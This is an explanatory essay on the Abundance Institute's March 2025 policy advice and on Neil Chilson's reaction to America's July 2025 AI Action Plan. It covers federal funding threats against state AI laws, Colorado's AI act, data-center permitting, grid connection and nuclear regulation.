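# The Abundance Institute's response to America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

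## The Institute, its March 2025 advice and the plan it answered

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which listed what the second Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence (AI). Broadly, the agencies were to loosen regulation, speed up the construction of data centers and their power supply, and get allied countries to use American technology. Neil Chilson and Josh T. Smith of the Abundance Institute, a small pro-technology think tank in Utah, had sent the government written advice in March 2025. Chilson discussed the plan in public within hours of its release.

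### The Institute and its people

Chris Koopman, a lawyer who earlier helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, founded the Abundance Institute and is its chief executive. The Institute's LinkedIn profile lists 2024 as the founding year and Salt Lake City as the headquarters. The Institute is a nonprofit with about twelve staff, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. The university became its host in March 2025, Deseret News reported that month in *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute in quest for unsurpassed societal impact*. Under the agreement, the university provides office space and the Institute adds "at the University of Utah" to its official name.

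Koopman's model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which according to the university flourished because it was free and unregulated. He wants the same freedom for AI and new sources of energy, the two fields the Institute works on first. The Abundance Institute's website presents fear as the main obstacle and says the Institute works to "shape public policies before emerging technologies go mainstream". The university's profile supports this view with old scares that now look silly, such as claims that bicycle riding caused appendicitis and that radio softened the brain. These examples suit the argument because they include only fears that came to nothing. Fears about asbestos and leaded petrol proved justified, and much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which kind of case AI will turn out to be.

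POLITICO has called the Institute libertarian. The Washington Post called it right-leaning, a description that also stands in a report on Jewish World Review.

The Institute is largely a group of colleagues who moved together from Koopman's former center, another Utah policy organization. Chilson, the head of AI policy, is a lawyer and computer scientist who was once chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency. *About Neil* (2025), a biography from a House hearing that April, also lists jobs at the center and at Stand Together, a large philanthropic network. Smith is the energy policy lead and writes a newsletter, *Powering Spaceship Earth*. IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith* records that he ran research programs at the center. Taylor Barkley, the director of public policy, directed the center's technology and innovation work after holding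 a similar post at Stand Together, according to ITIF's *Taylor Barkley*.

The Institute's funding is poorly documented. *Neil Chilson*, an entry in LittleSis, a watchdog database of ties between people and organisations, labels the Institute "Koch-backed" and describes Stand Together Trust as a grantmaker controlled by affiliates of Koch Industries. Chilson and Barkley both previously worked at Stand Together, which makes Koch funding plausible but does not establish that the Institute received a grant, or how large it was.

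### From executive order to plan

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to produce a plan for doing so. On 6 February the National Science Foundation and the office that coordinates federal computing research issued a request for information (RFI), a call for public comment, on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The comment period closed on 15 March, and the White House later published more than 10,000 comments from companies, universities, local governments and private citizens.

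*Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, names the plan's three authors: OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also national security adviser. The plan recommends over 90 federal actions, Steakin (2025) reported for ABC News in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*.

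But recommendations are not binding. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, pointed out on the day of release that a task is very unlikely to get done unless an order requires an agency to do it by a deadline. The president signed three such orders the same day, which the White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists beside the plan. One promotes the export of American AI, another speeds up federal permits for data centers, and the third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns which language models agencies may buy.

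The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists the plan's three "pillars": accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policy documents, shows the layout most clearly. Each heading is followed by a paragraph or two of aims and then a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name a lead agency.

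The innovation pillar starts with "red tape", including the proposal to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It then covers free speech in AI systems, open models, adoption, workers, manufacturing, scientific research, data, and research on how AI systems work and how to test them. Chilson thought this pillar was the least well-defined of the three because it included so many different things. The infrastructure pillar covers permits, energy, chip factories, cybersecurity and the labor force to build it all. The international pillar covers exports of American AI, controls on what rivals can buy, the assessment of national security risks, and biosecurity.

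### The March filing

Chilson and Smith (2025) submitted *Comment on Request for Information* in response to the RFI on 14 March, a day before it closed. The document has the Institute's name at the top, but under the date is a disclaimer that the views are those of the two authors "and do not necessarily reflect those of the Abundance Institute". It is therefore safest to attribute the proposals to Chilson and Smith, even though the introduction describes the Institute's mission and the text uses "we" throughout.

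The form is plain. There are four recommendations on AI and four on energy, each of them a "Problem" followed by the actions the authors wanted the executive branch to take. On AI the subjects are:

- conflicting state laws on AI;
- White House control over how federal agencies regulate AI;
- the release of unstructured federal data (text, images, audio) for training AI models;
- legal liability for harm, which the authors wanted to rest on the businesses that deploy a model and not on its developer.

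On energy they are:

- faster connection of power plants and large electricity users to the grid;
- quicker environmental permits for energy projects of every kind;
- the radiation standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
- a lawsuit against that commission by Utah, Texas and the reactor company Last Energy, which the authors wanted the government to settle in the plaintiffs' favor.

The filing ends with a reading list of sixteen items, which gives a fair idea of where the advice came from. Fourteen were either published under the Institute's name or written by people its website listed as staff or fellows. The other two are papers on government data from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Barkley did not write the filing, but he co-wrote two works on the list, one on the repeal of President Biden's AI order and one, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, on public fear of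 the technology.

Chilson and Smith also stated that the government could reuse their text in the plan without attribution, which makes their influence hard to trace. Where the plan resembles their filing, the drafters may have taken the idea from them, taken it from any of several thousand other commenters, or come up with it themselves. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements from the day after the plan's release, the AI company Anthropic, the Business Software Alliance and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors each said that the plan reflected their recommendations. A match between the filing and the plan shows that Chilson and Smith got something they wanted, but it is weak evidence that they caused it.

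### The reactions, and Chilson's verdict

Chilson gave his first and fullest response on a panel that Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025) recorded a few hours after the plan's release on 23 July, apparently while the president was still giving his speech on it. They posted it the next day on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law. Also on the 24th, he gave a newspaper interview, carried by Jewish World Review, which reported that he "generally supported" the plan. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted him the same week in *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation*. He also discussed the plan on POLITICO Tech and with Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, on a podcast that Gingrich 360 summarises. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, a news story on the site of the North Carolina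 television station WCCB Charlotte, includes further comments from him. Most of the short press quotations concern the order on "woke" AI, so the panel is much the best source for his view of the plan as a whole.

Neither Barkley nor the Institute as an organization is known to have made a statement on the plan, and neither appears in the White House's long list of endorsements.

Kevin Frazier, the panel's host, asked each guest for a tweet-length reaction. Chilson answered that the plan continued the administration's move away from its predecessor's "overly cautious, risk fearing approach" and treated AI as "a giant opportunity that the United States needs to seize". He expected the new attitude to last as long as China stayed in the AI race, because rivalry weakens the argument that American caution is enough to keep the country safe.

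This is hard to dispute as a description of the plan's tone, but it is too simple as a description of the whole document. The plan's first section presents regulation as the threat and says Biden's AI order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Another section of the same pillar begins by admitting that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", then proposes a research program on interpreting and controlling them. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, also on the panel, thought the administration had balanced innovation with managing risk. She noted that both people worried about AI safety and people who want to go faster were praising the plan online. The earlier caution survived mostly as research and measurement. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the plan says plenty about testing models for dangerous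 abilities but nothing about what should happen when a model turns out to have them.

Chilson was warmest about the plan's support for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. He called the early section on them "very gratifying" and said that such strong support had not been "a foregone conclusion". Frazier recalled that critics had long attacked open models as a gift to China or as a tool for people who want to build biological weapons. The plan favored open models because startups can build on them without depending on their makers, businesses and governments can run them on sensitive data that they could not send to an outside company, and academics need access to a model's parameters for rigorous experiments. It added that open models could become world standards in some fields, and that America should want those models to be its own. It left developers to decide whether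 to release their models openly.

The actions under that heading are more modest than the language. Most would widen access to computing power, for example through spot and forward markets where a startup could buy computing time without a long contract. One would have the Commerce Department bring people together to encourage smaller businesses to use open models. In March, Chilson and Smith had argued that broad liability for developers would fall hardest on small and open-source projects, which can least afford lawsuits, but none of the actions in the open-source section deals with liability. Chilson was pleased with the administration's declared position, and he was right that it could have gone the other way.

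Chilson praised the plan's focus on adoption because he thought adoption was already a problem. Frazier had said it would become central once AI reached human level or beyond. Chilson objected that even if all development stopped that day, spreading existing products through the economy would still bring "a huge amount of benefit". The plan similarly identifies slow uptake as the bottleneck, above all in large organisations and in fields like healthcare, where distrust and complicated rules hold people back. One of its remedies is "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools with the cooperation of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. Chilson and Smith had also asked for a sandbox, but their proposal was more specific, with agencies signing time-limited agreements to relax particular rules for each participant. The plan's short description has firms testing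 quickly and sharing their results, and does not mention relaxing any rule.

He commented briefly and favorably on the plan's approach to workers, saying that training people to use AI was "hard to disagree with" and that many details remained open. The part about building struck him as fairly new. The country would need large numbers of electricians and plumbers for data centers and power plants, and those are new jobs, whereas most talk of retraining concerns people who have lost old ones. None of the eight recommendations in the March filing is about training, so he was welcoming something he and Smith had not asked for.

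Others were less impressed. Frazier said that governments had been promising to "reskill" workers for decades, and that he could not find much detail on why this attempt would go better. Fist noted that the plan does not contain the word "immigration". He thought training schemes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, had not been hugely successful, and his own institute had found that more than half of the top AI startups of the previous two years had at least one immigrant co-founder. Reason, which is on Chilson's side of politics, called the plan's use of federal education and workforce money "doomed", arguing that subsidies crowd out private spending and encourage bad investment. Chilson did not take up that argument on the panel, and he was easier on the administration on this subject than the magazine was.

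Chilson also excused the plan's omission of copyright, even though AI companies badly want to know whether they may train models on protected works and the president raised the subject in his speech that day. Egan attributed the omission to politics, while Chilson said the executive branch can do little about copyright beyond commissioning a report. Chilson's main complaint was that the threat to withhold money from states was too weak.

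## State AI laws and the threat to withhold federal money

Chilson had wanted such a threat for months. In March, Chilson and Smith had asked for a funding condition that named departments and programs.

At the end of February 2025, state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills, according to the bill tracker MultiState, and Chilson and Smith expected the number to pass 1,000 by the end of the sessions. They thought the federal government had to step in because state laws would create a "patchwork of conflicting overregulation" that held American developers back, and China was ready to take the lead if the United States slowed.

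The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, because most never become law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) reported that states had passed dozens of AI-specific laws over three years, and some of those dealt with narrow matters such as pornographic deepfakes. The filing also does not name two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Its one example is Colorado's SB 24-205, a broad law from May 2024 that, Chilson and Smith wrote, "no one knows how to implement". They also wrote that other states, some of them led by Republicans, were considering similar laws, and cited a January article by Koopman about Texas.

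State rules that differ without conflicting are still expensive to follow, especially for a small firm without a legal department. So the argument still holds if "conflicting" is weakened to "costly". But Chilson and Smith did not try to estimate the cost, and without an estimate it is hard to judge whether state laws could decide a race with China.

### What Chilson and Smith wanted done

They proposed an executive order declaring that the country should have one "light touch" set of AI rules. It would contain four measures against state laws:

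- Departments including Commerce, Education, Energy and Transportation would publish guidance on when a state's AI rules made it ineligible for federal money. The filing named two sources of money: the CHIPS Act and BEAD, the federal fund of about $42 billion for broadband in the states.
- Agencies would give priority to permits for projects in states with AI-friendly rules.
- Federal contractors supplying AI would be exempt from state AI rules that hindered their work on the contract.
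- The FTC would send comments to state legislatures on how proposed AI laws would affect competition.

Chilson and Smith also wanted Congress to preempt restrictive state laws, which means displacing them with federal law. They suggested three approaches. One would limit developers' liability for damage that other people cause with a general-purpose model. Another, a "safe harbor", would free developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed a light set of practices. The third, a "right to compute", would allow government to restrict the private use of computing power only where it could show a compelling need.

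These proposals differ considerably in legal strength. The FTC can send comments without any new power, and Congress can override state law. A president generally cannot, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, so declaring contractors exempt might achieve little. The CHIPS Act is an odd choice because most of its subsidies go to chip makers, which would lose money over state laws they did not pass and may well have opposed.

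Chilson and Smith's last proposal was for the Attorney General to prepare a brief and a strategy in support of a private lawsuit based on the "dormant commerce clause". The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and judges have inferred from this a limit on what states may do even when Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and in some cases may not burden interstate trade too heavily.

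Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that such suits would defeat the laws most often mentioned as targets. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state interests, and even supporters of these suits mostly accept that the AI laws don't discriminate in this way. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens on trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. But *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there to benefit its growers, and the Court noted that the rule was not a safety law. To strike down an AI safety law under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that the legislature was wrong about the benefits. Bullock thinks this is unlikely, though he expects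 that courts would strike down a law that exempted in-state developers.

### The July wording

The plan adopted only the funding condition and made it vaguer. In AGORA's copy, the plan directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs". "Consistent with applicable law", those agencies should consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The introduction to this part says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but does not define a prudent law. The funding condition does not mention BEAD or the CHIPS Act.

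The plan also called for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934, which Chilson and Smith had not requested. This looks like a search for a power to preempt state laws, and most lawyers who have commented doubt that the FCC has one. Its authority covers telephone lines, the airwaves and cable television. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School told Bloomberg Government that the agency might have something to say about state rules on labeling AI content in election ads, but that "there probably isn't much there". Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

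On the panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Chilson called the funding recommendation "pretty soft", with "a lot of squishiness in it". He would have preferred something stronger, but he suggested that people "howling" about it should read the language and take some comfort. He also noted that the recommendation borrowed from the Senate version of the moratorium on state AI laws.

That moratorium had failed three weeks earlier. The House had passed a version in the budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the Senate push for a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, considered a compromise and then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Just before the July 4 holiday, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In *Trump AI Action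 Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*, Venzke (2025) contrasted that vote with the White House's decision to try again so soon. By the end, the Senate text had also become a funding condition. According to Bullock, the final drafts put BEAD money at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funds. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) also described the plan's clause as a nod to Cruz.

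Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the new version was worse in one respect because it was less clear. The moratorium "essentially said no state laws", he said in StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump's AI Action Plan*. "That's not good, but it's clear." He said the plan created "an arbitrary standard" under which agencies could review and revoke any discretionary grant.

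Chilson and Hall can both be right. The wording requires very little, as Chilson observed, since an agency that considers a state's "climate" and then pays in full has complied. But an agency that wanted to punish a state could also find plenty of room in the wording to do so, which was Hall's concern. Critics still have reason to worry, despite Chilson's suggestion that they relax, because a state legislator who cannot tell which laws will cost the state money may drop a harmless bill to be safe. The vagueness also works against Chilson's own purpose, since a state willing to change its law would not know what to change. The guidance he and Smith had proposed in March would have been harsher, but it would have met part of Hall's objection.

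### Could Colorado have lost its broadband money?

Colorado's SB 24-205 is the obvious test case for the threat to withhold federal money. It required developers and deployers of certain AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. It covered decisions on jobs, loans, education, health care, housing and insurance, and required heavy record-keeping. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed it but was urging legislators to revise or delay it before it took effect in February 2026. Eric Null, a colleague of Hall's, told Bloomberg Government that it would probably fail a federal review.

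Even then, the July wording would be hard to apply to BEAD. The money has to be "AI-related", which is a doubtful description of a program that builds broadband networks. It also has to be discretionary, but Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states. Finally, Colorado's law has to be capable of making the grant less effective. Bullock finds it hard to imagine that transparency rules for AI companies would significantly affect broadband construction, and a rule about biased hiring software seems just as unlikely to.

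On an ordinary reading, Colorado keeps its federal money. But Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, shows that an official could reach the opposite result by reading "AI-related" to include the infrastructure that AI depends on, and "hinder" to include slowing a program down. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that the condition was "pretty narrow" if it covered only genuine AI programs, but "a much larger cudgel" if it covered broadband.

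If the official cut the money, Colorado could sue. The Supreme Court allows the federal government to attach conditions to grants, but only if the state has clear notice of them when it accepts the money, they relate to the program's purpose, and they do not amount to coercion.

Colorado's best argument would be that it lacked notice. The government allocated BEAD money to the states in June 2023, almost a year before Polis signed the AI law and two years before the plan. Venzke argues that the plan would impose conditions retroactively on existing funding. The government could reply that an allocation is not yet a payment, and that it had already rewritten the program's rules in June 2025. Still, no state could tell from the phrase "AI regulatory climate" what it was supposed to do.

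Colorado would also have a good argument that the condition is unrelated to the grant's purpose, since its law concerns unfair decisions about people and BEAD funds internet connections. Coercion would be much harder to prove. The Supreme Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that refused to expand Medicaid risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, over a tenth of a typical state's budget. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Bullock thinks a coercion claim over BEAD is at least arguable, but a single broadband grant looks closer to the highway case.

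A ruling on transport grants would help the state. The Department of Transportation had required grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island held that this condition exceeded the department's powers under the grant laws, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

BEAD, however, is better protected against lawsuits. Congress exempted decisions under the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary. The BEAD statute also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that these protections do not cover an agency acting entirely outside its powers, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow. Even a state that won might wait years for its money.

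Conditions on new money would be easier to defend. Goodman expected AI-related conditions on future grants for data centers or power plants to survive. Chilson and Smith's proposal for published guidance could have worked for such programs, but it was a bad fit for BEAD, the program they named.

### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like the March filing, it starts by objecting to a "patchwork" of state rules, and it singles out Colorado's law. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to issue a notice making the listed states ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are for uses other than building networks, and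 Bullock put them at more than $21 billion, about half the program.

| Chilson and Smith's request, March 2025 | Plan, July 2025 | Order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on which AI laws cost a state federal money, naming CHIPS and BEAD | Agencies consider a state's "climate"; no program named | A list of onerous laws; listed states lose BEAD non-deployment funds; agencies review other grants |
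| Priority permits in AI-friendly states | Absent | Absent |
| Exemption for federal contractors | Absent | Absent |
| FTC comments to state legislatures | Absent | An FTC statement on when federal law overrides state rules that alter AI outputs |
| Preemption by Congress | Absent | White House advisers draft a proposal |
| Support for private dormant commerce clause suits | Absent | A Justice Department task force sues states itself |

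The order is much closer to the filing than the plan was, and it goes further on lawsuits. Agencies reviewing their other grants could ask a state for a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. Chilson's complaint about softness would be hard to make about the order. Here too, the resemblance is weak evidence that the filing influenced the order, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also argued for a dormant commerce clause challenge, and the Senate's moratorium already included the BEAD threat.

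For Colorado, the order cleared up most of what was unclear in the July wording. It named BEAD, so nobody had to decide whether broadband was "AI-related", and a state could at least learn from a published list which law was the problem. The link between AI rules and broadband was still weak. The president told Commerce to explain in its notice how fragmented state AI laws threatened efforts to build networks and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously" but still considered the funding section the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation.

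He also cited a point that two conservative critics, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, had made about the moratorium. Small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep regulating. The condition would therefore put the most pressure on states politically closer to the administration, and perhaps hardly any on the states whose laws matter most to AI companies.

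### What had happened by late 2026

The Commerce Department's list and notice were due by 11 March 2026. That summer, it was still unclear how the department would enforce the AI condition, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep their non-deployment money.

Arielle Roth, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, promised guidance "this summer" on using the money. In early September the agency instead announced a new round of network building, funded from the roughly $21 billion left over, and said guidance on other uses would come later (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month senators from both parties were still pressing for an answer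 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Ten months after the order, states were still waiting for the guidance, whether they had strict AI laws or none.

NTIA was willing to use broadband money as leverage on other subjects. In early November California accepted its BEAD funding but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone, as Neenan reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). The agency held to its conditions, with $1.4 billion at stake, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). Because those rules concern telecommunications, the federal government has a better case against them than it would against an AI law.

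Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205 in April 2026, and on 14 May the state replaced the law with SB 26-189, which companies must follow from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology and more on its effects on people. In October enforcement was suspended because of the lawsuit, and the state's attorney general was preparing a hearing on detailed rules, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

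The federal threat may have helped Polis get the law repealed, but he had wanted changes from the start and had even supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal in July still singled out the old law after the repeal.

Other states kept legislating. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that legislators had moved away from sweeping laws, such as those that hold developers responsible for bias, toward narrower ones on children's chatbots, AI at work and preventing catastrophes. Levy attributed this shift to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills they thought were too hard on the industry. The shift is partly what Chilson and Smith wanted, but it came about through state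 politics, and the number of different state rules kept growing. In October 2026, for example, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI had played a part.

A lasting answer would have to come from Congress because a later president could undo the executive actions. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which took the Abundance Institute's side of the debate, had also argued that Congress would have to act. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft resembles the safe harbor proposed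 in the March filing, which would also give developers relief from state rules in exchange for following federal ones. In late October the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted.

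## Data centers, permits and electricity

Half of the March filing is about electricity, because Chilson and Smith thought red tape was keeping AI companies from getting enough of it. The plan's infrastructure pillar begins with the same concern, that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. The plan includes much of what Chilson and Smith wanted on permits, but less of what they wanted on the grid. It includes neither of their two requests on nuclear regulation.

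### Connecting to the grid

The developer of a new power plant has to wait while the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the plant's output, and often has to pay for grid upgrades. Chilson and Smith wanted the president to direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the major grid operators outside Texas, to speed up the process, with the goal of approving and connecting new plants and new large electricity users within one year.

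Chilson and Smith's model was Texas, which uses a "connect and manage" approach. A plant there can connect to the grid after a fairly limited study, and in return its owner accepts that the operator may order it to cut output when the lines are overloaded. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, runs a capacity market, which pays plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. Before a plant can sell that promise, PJM has to model whether its power would reach customers then. A developer can give up the capacity payments and sell only energy, but they noted that the application takes just as long, so hardly anyone does.

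The Abundance Institute asked for new FERC rules on capacity markets and on connecting large users to the grid. The rules would give credit to a data center that has its own generators, sits next to a power plant, or can move computing work elsewhere when the local grid is under strain.

Chilson and Smith's evidence was that Texas added 25 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023, while PJM, in second place, added 15 GW. Texas added 67 percent more, which they rounded to "about 70%" and then overstated as "almost double". Relative to grid size, though, Texas's lead was larger than they claimed, because PJM's peak demand is close to twice as high.

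The comparison leaves out that Texas built mostly wind, solar and batteries. A gigawatt of solar panels produces far less energy in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity. Texas has plenty of cheap, sunny and windy land, and had already paid for long power lines to bring wind power to its cities. The period also includes the winter storm of February 2021, when the Texas grid cut off power to millions of homes and more than 200 people died. That failure had more to do with frozen gas equipment, and quick connections did not cause it. But Texas doesn't pay plants to hold capacity in reserve, and anyone recommending its system should consider reliability as well as speed.

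The plan has no one-year target. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* notes that neither the plan nor the permitting order of the same day expressly directs FERC to do anything. In AGORA's copy of the plan, the four grid recommendations do not name a lead agency. They favor keeping existing plants open, drawing on backup generators at peak times, upgrading lines, and finding "new and novel ways" for large users to manage their consumption when the grid is short of power. The last of these is close to what Chilson and Smith wanted. Three months after the plan's release, Energy Secretary Chris Wright came closer by asking FERC to consider rules for connecting large users.

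### Environmental reviews

NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or permit. The most thorough study, which most federal actions don't need, is called an environmental impact statement. Chilson and Smith gave a median time of 2.2 years and an average of 3.8 years for statements finished in 2024, and said that two out of three reviews exceed the legal limit of two years. Their footnote says a few very slow projects may be raising the average. The median is only slightly over the limit, and Congress set that limit in June 2023, so agencies began at least half of the 2024 statements before it existed.

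Chilson and Smith wanted agencies to consider only direct, significant and foreseeable effects, and to ignore indirect and cumulative ones. One agency would lead each review, and the others would work at the same time. They also wanted many more categorical exclusions, and wanted every agency to be able to use any other agency's exclusions.

On the panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Tim Fist explained that an agency can't use an exclusion to exempt an entire large reactor, but it can exempt soil sampling, preliminary design or the installation of transformers, all of which add months to a project. Chilson and Smith's list was bolder, and included next-generation reactors on pre-approved sites and "domestic energy extraction and production activities". An exclusion is meant for actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, so it is hard to see how coal mining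 or oil drilling in general could qualify.

The plan called for agencies to share exclusions and create new ones, but limited the new ones to "data center-related actions" that pass the usual test. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), turned this into instructions, giving agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers needing more than 100 megawatts, or the equipment and power supply those centers depend on. The order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. It also moves projects toward FAST-41, a program that publishes permit timetables, and opens federal land to them, as Chilson and Smith had asked for energy projects.

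Fist called the plan's steps "pretty modest" and said that only Congress could make a big difference. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar point in *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* (Plautz and Marshall, 2025). He said that opponents could still sue, and that a court would decide for itself whether an agency had reviewed a project properly. But he expected the government to win more of these cases after a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that NEPA does not require agencies to consider a project's far-reaching effects. That ruling, which was separate from the plan, met much of Chilson and Smith's first request.

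A bigger limitation is that NEPA does not apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that even where federal reviews get faster, developers still need state air and water permits and local approval of the site. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan overlooks industry's looming power crisis* (2025) quoted John Miller, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who found no new policy in the plan that would relieve the near-term shortage of power infrastructure. He thought this was partly because so many of the constraints were matters of state and local policy.

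### Nuclear power

Chilson and Smith introduced their nuclear proposals by comparing two plants. Connecticut Yankee, which opened in 1968, took five years and $1 billion in today's money. "Vogtle's nuclear reactor" in Georgia took 14 years and over $30 billion before it was fully running in 2024. But the Vogtle project built two reactors, with nearly four times Connecticut Yankee's output, so the cost per unit of capacity rose about eightfold, which is still terrible, rather than thirtyfold. Chilson and Smith blamed regulation, which may well have contributed, but Vogtle was also the first American project to use a new reactor design, and its reactor supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction.

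Chilson and Smith most wanted to replace the linear no-threshold model, a rule which assumes that every extra unit of radiation adds the same risk of cancer, however small the dose. Under this model, a thousand people who each receive 1 millisievert would suffer as many extra cancers as ten people who each receive 100. If no dose is harmless, it makes sense to reduce exposure even below the legal limits, and regulators require operators to keep it "as low as reasonably achievable". Chilson and Smith objected that this duty has no clear end, because a regulator may take a company's savings as evidence that it could have afforded more protection. They asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for cost-conscious thresholds and a model that includes both the dose and how quickly a person receives it.

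The claim that the present model ignores dosage is wrong, because the model calculates risk from the dose. It does ignore timing, and the body may repair damage better when a dose is spread over many years than when it comes all at once. At low doses the effects are too small to measure reliably, so the argument has gone on for decades. South Korea has built reactors much more cheaply under radiation rules based on the same model, so replacing it would probably not return costs to their 1968 level. The plan supports nuclear fission but leaves radiation standards alone. An executive order of May 2025 had already directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and the duty to keep reducing exposure.

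The last proposal was to settle the suit that Texas, Utah and Last Energy brought in December 2024. The plaintiffs argued that the NRC has no authority over some small reactors. If they won, states would probably take over licensing those reactors, according to E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*. Last Energy's reactor sits in a sealed container with twelve-inch steel walls, according to the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025).

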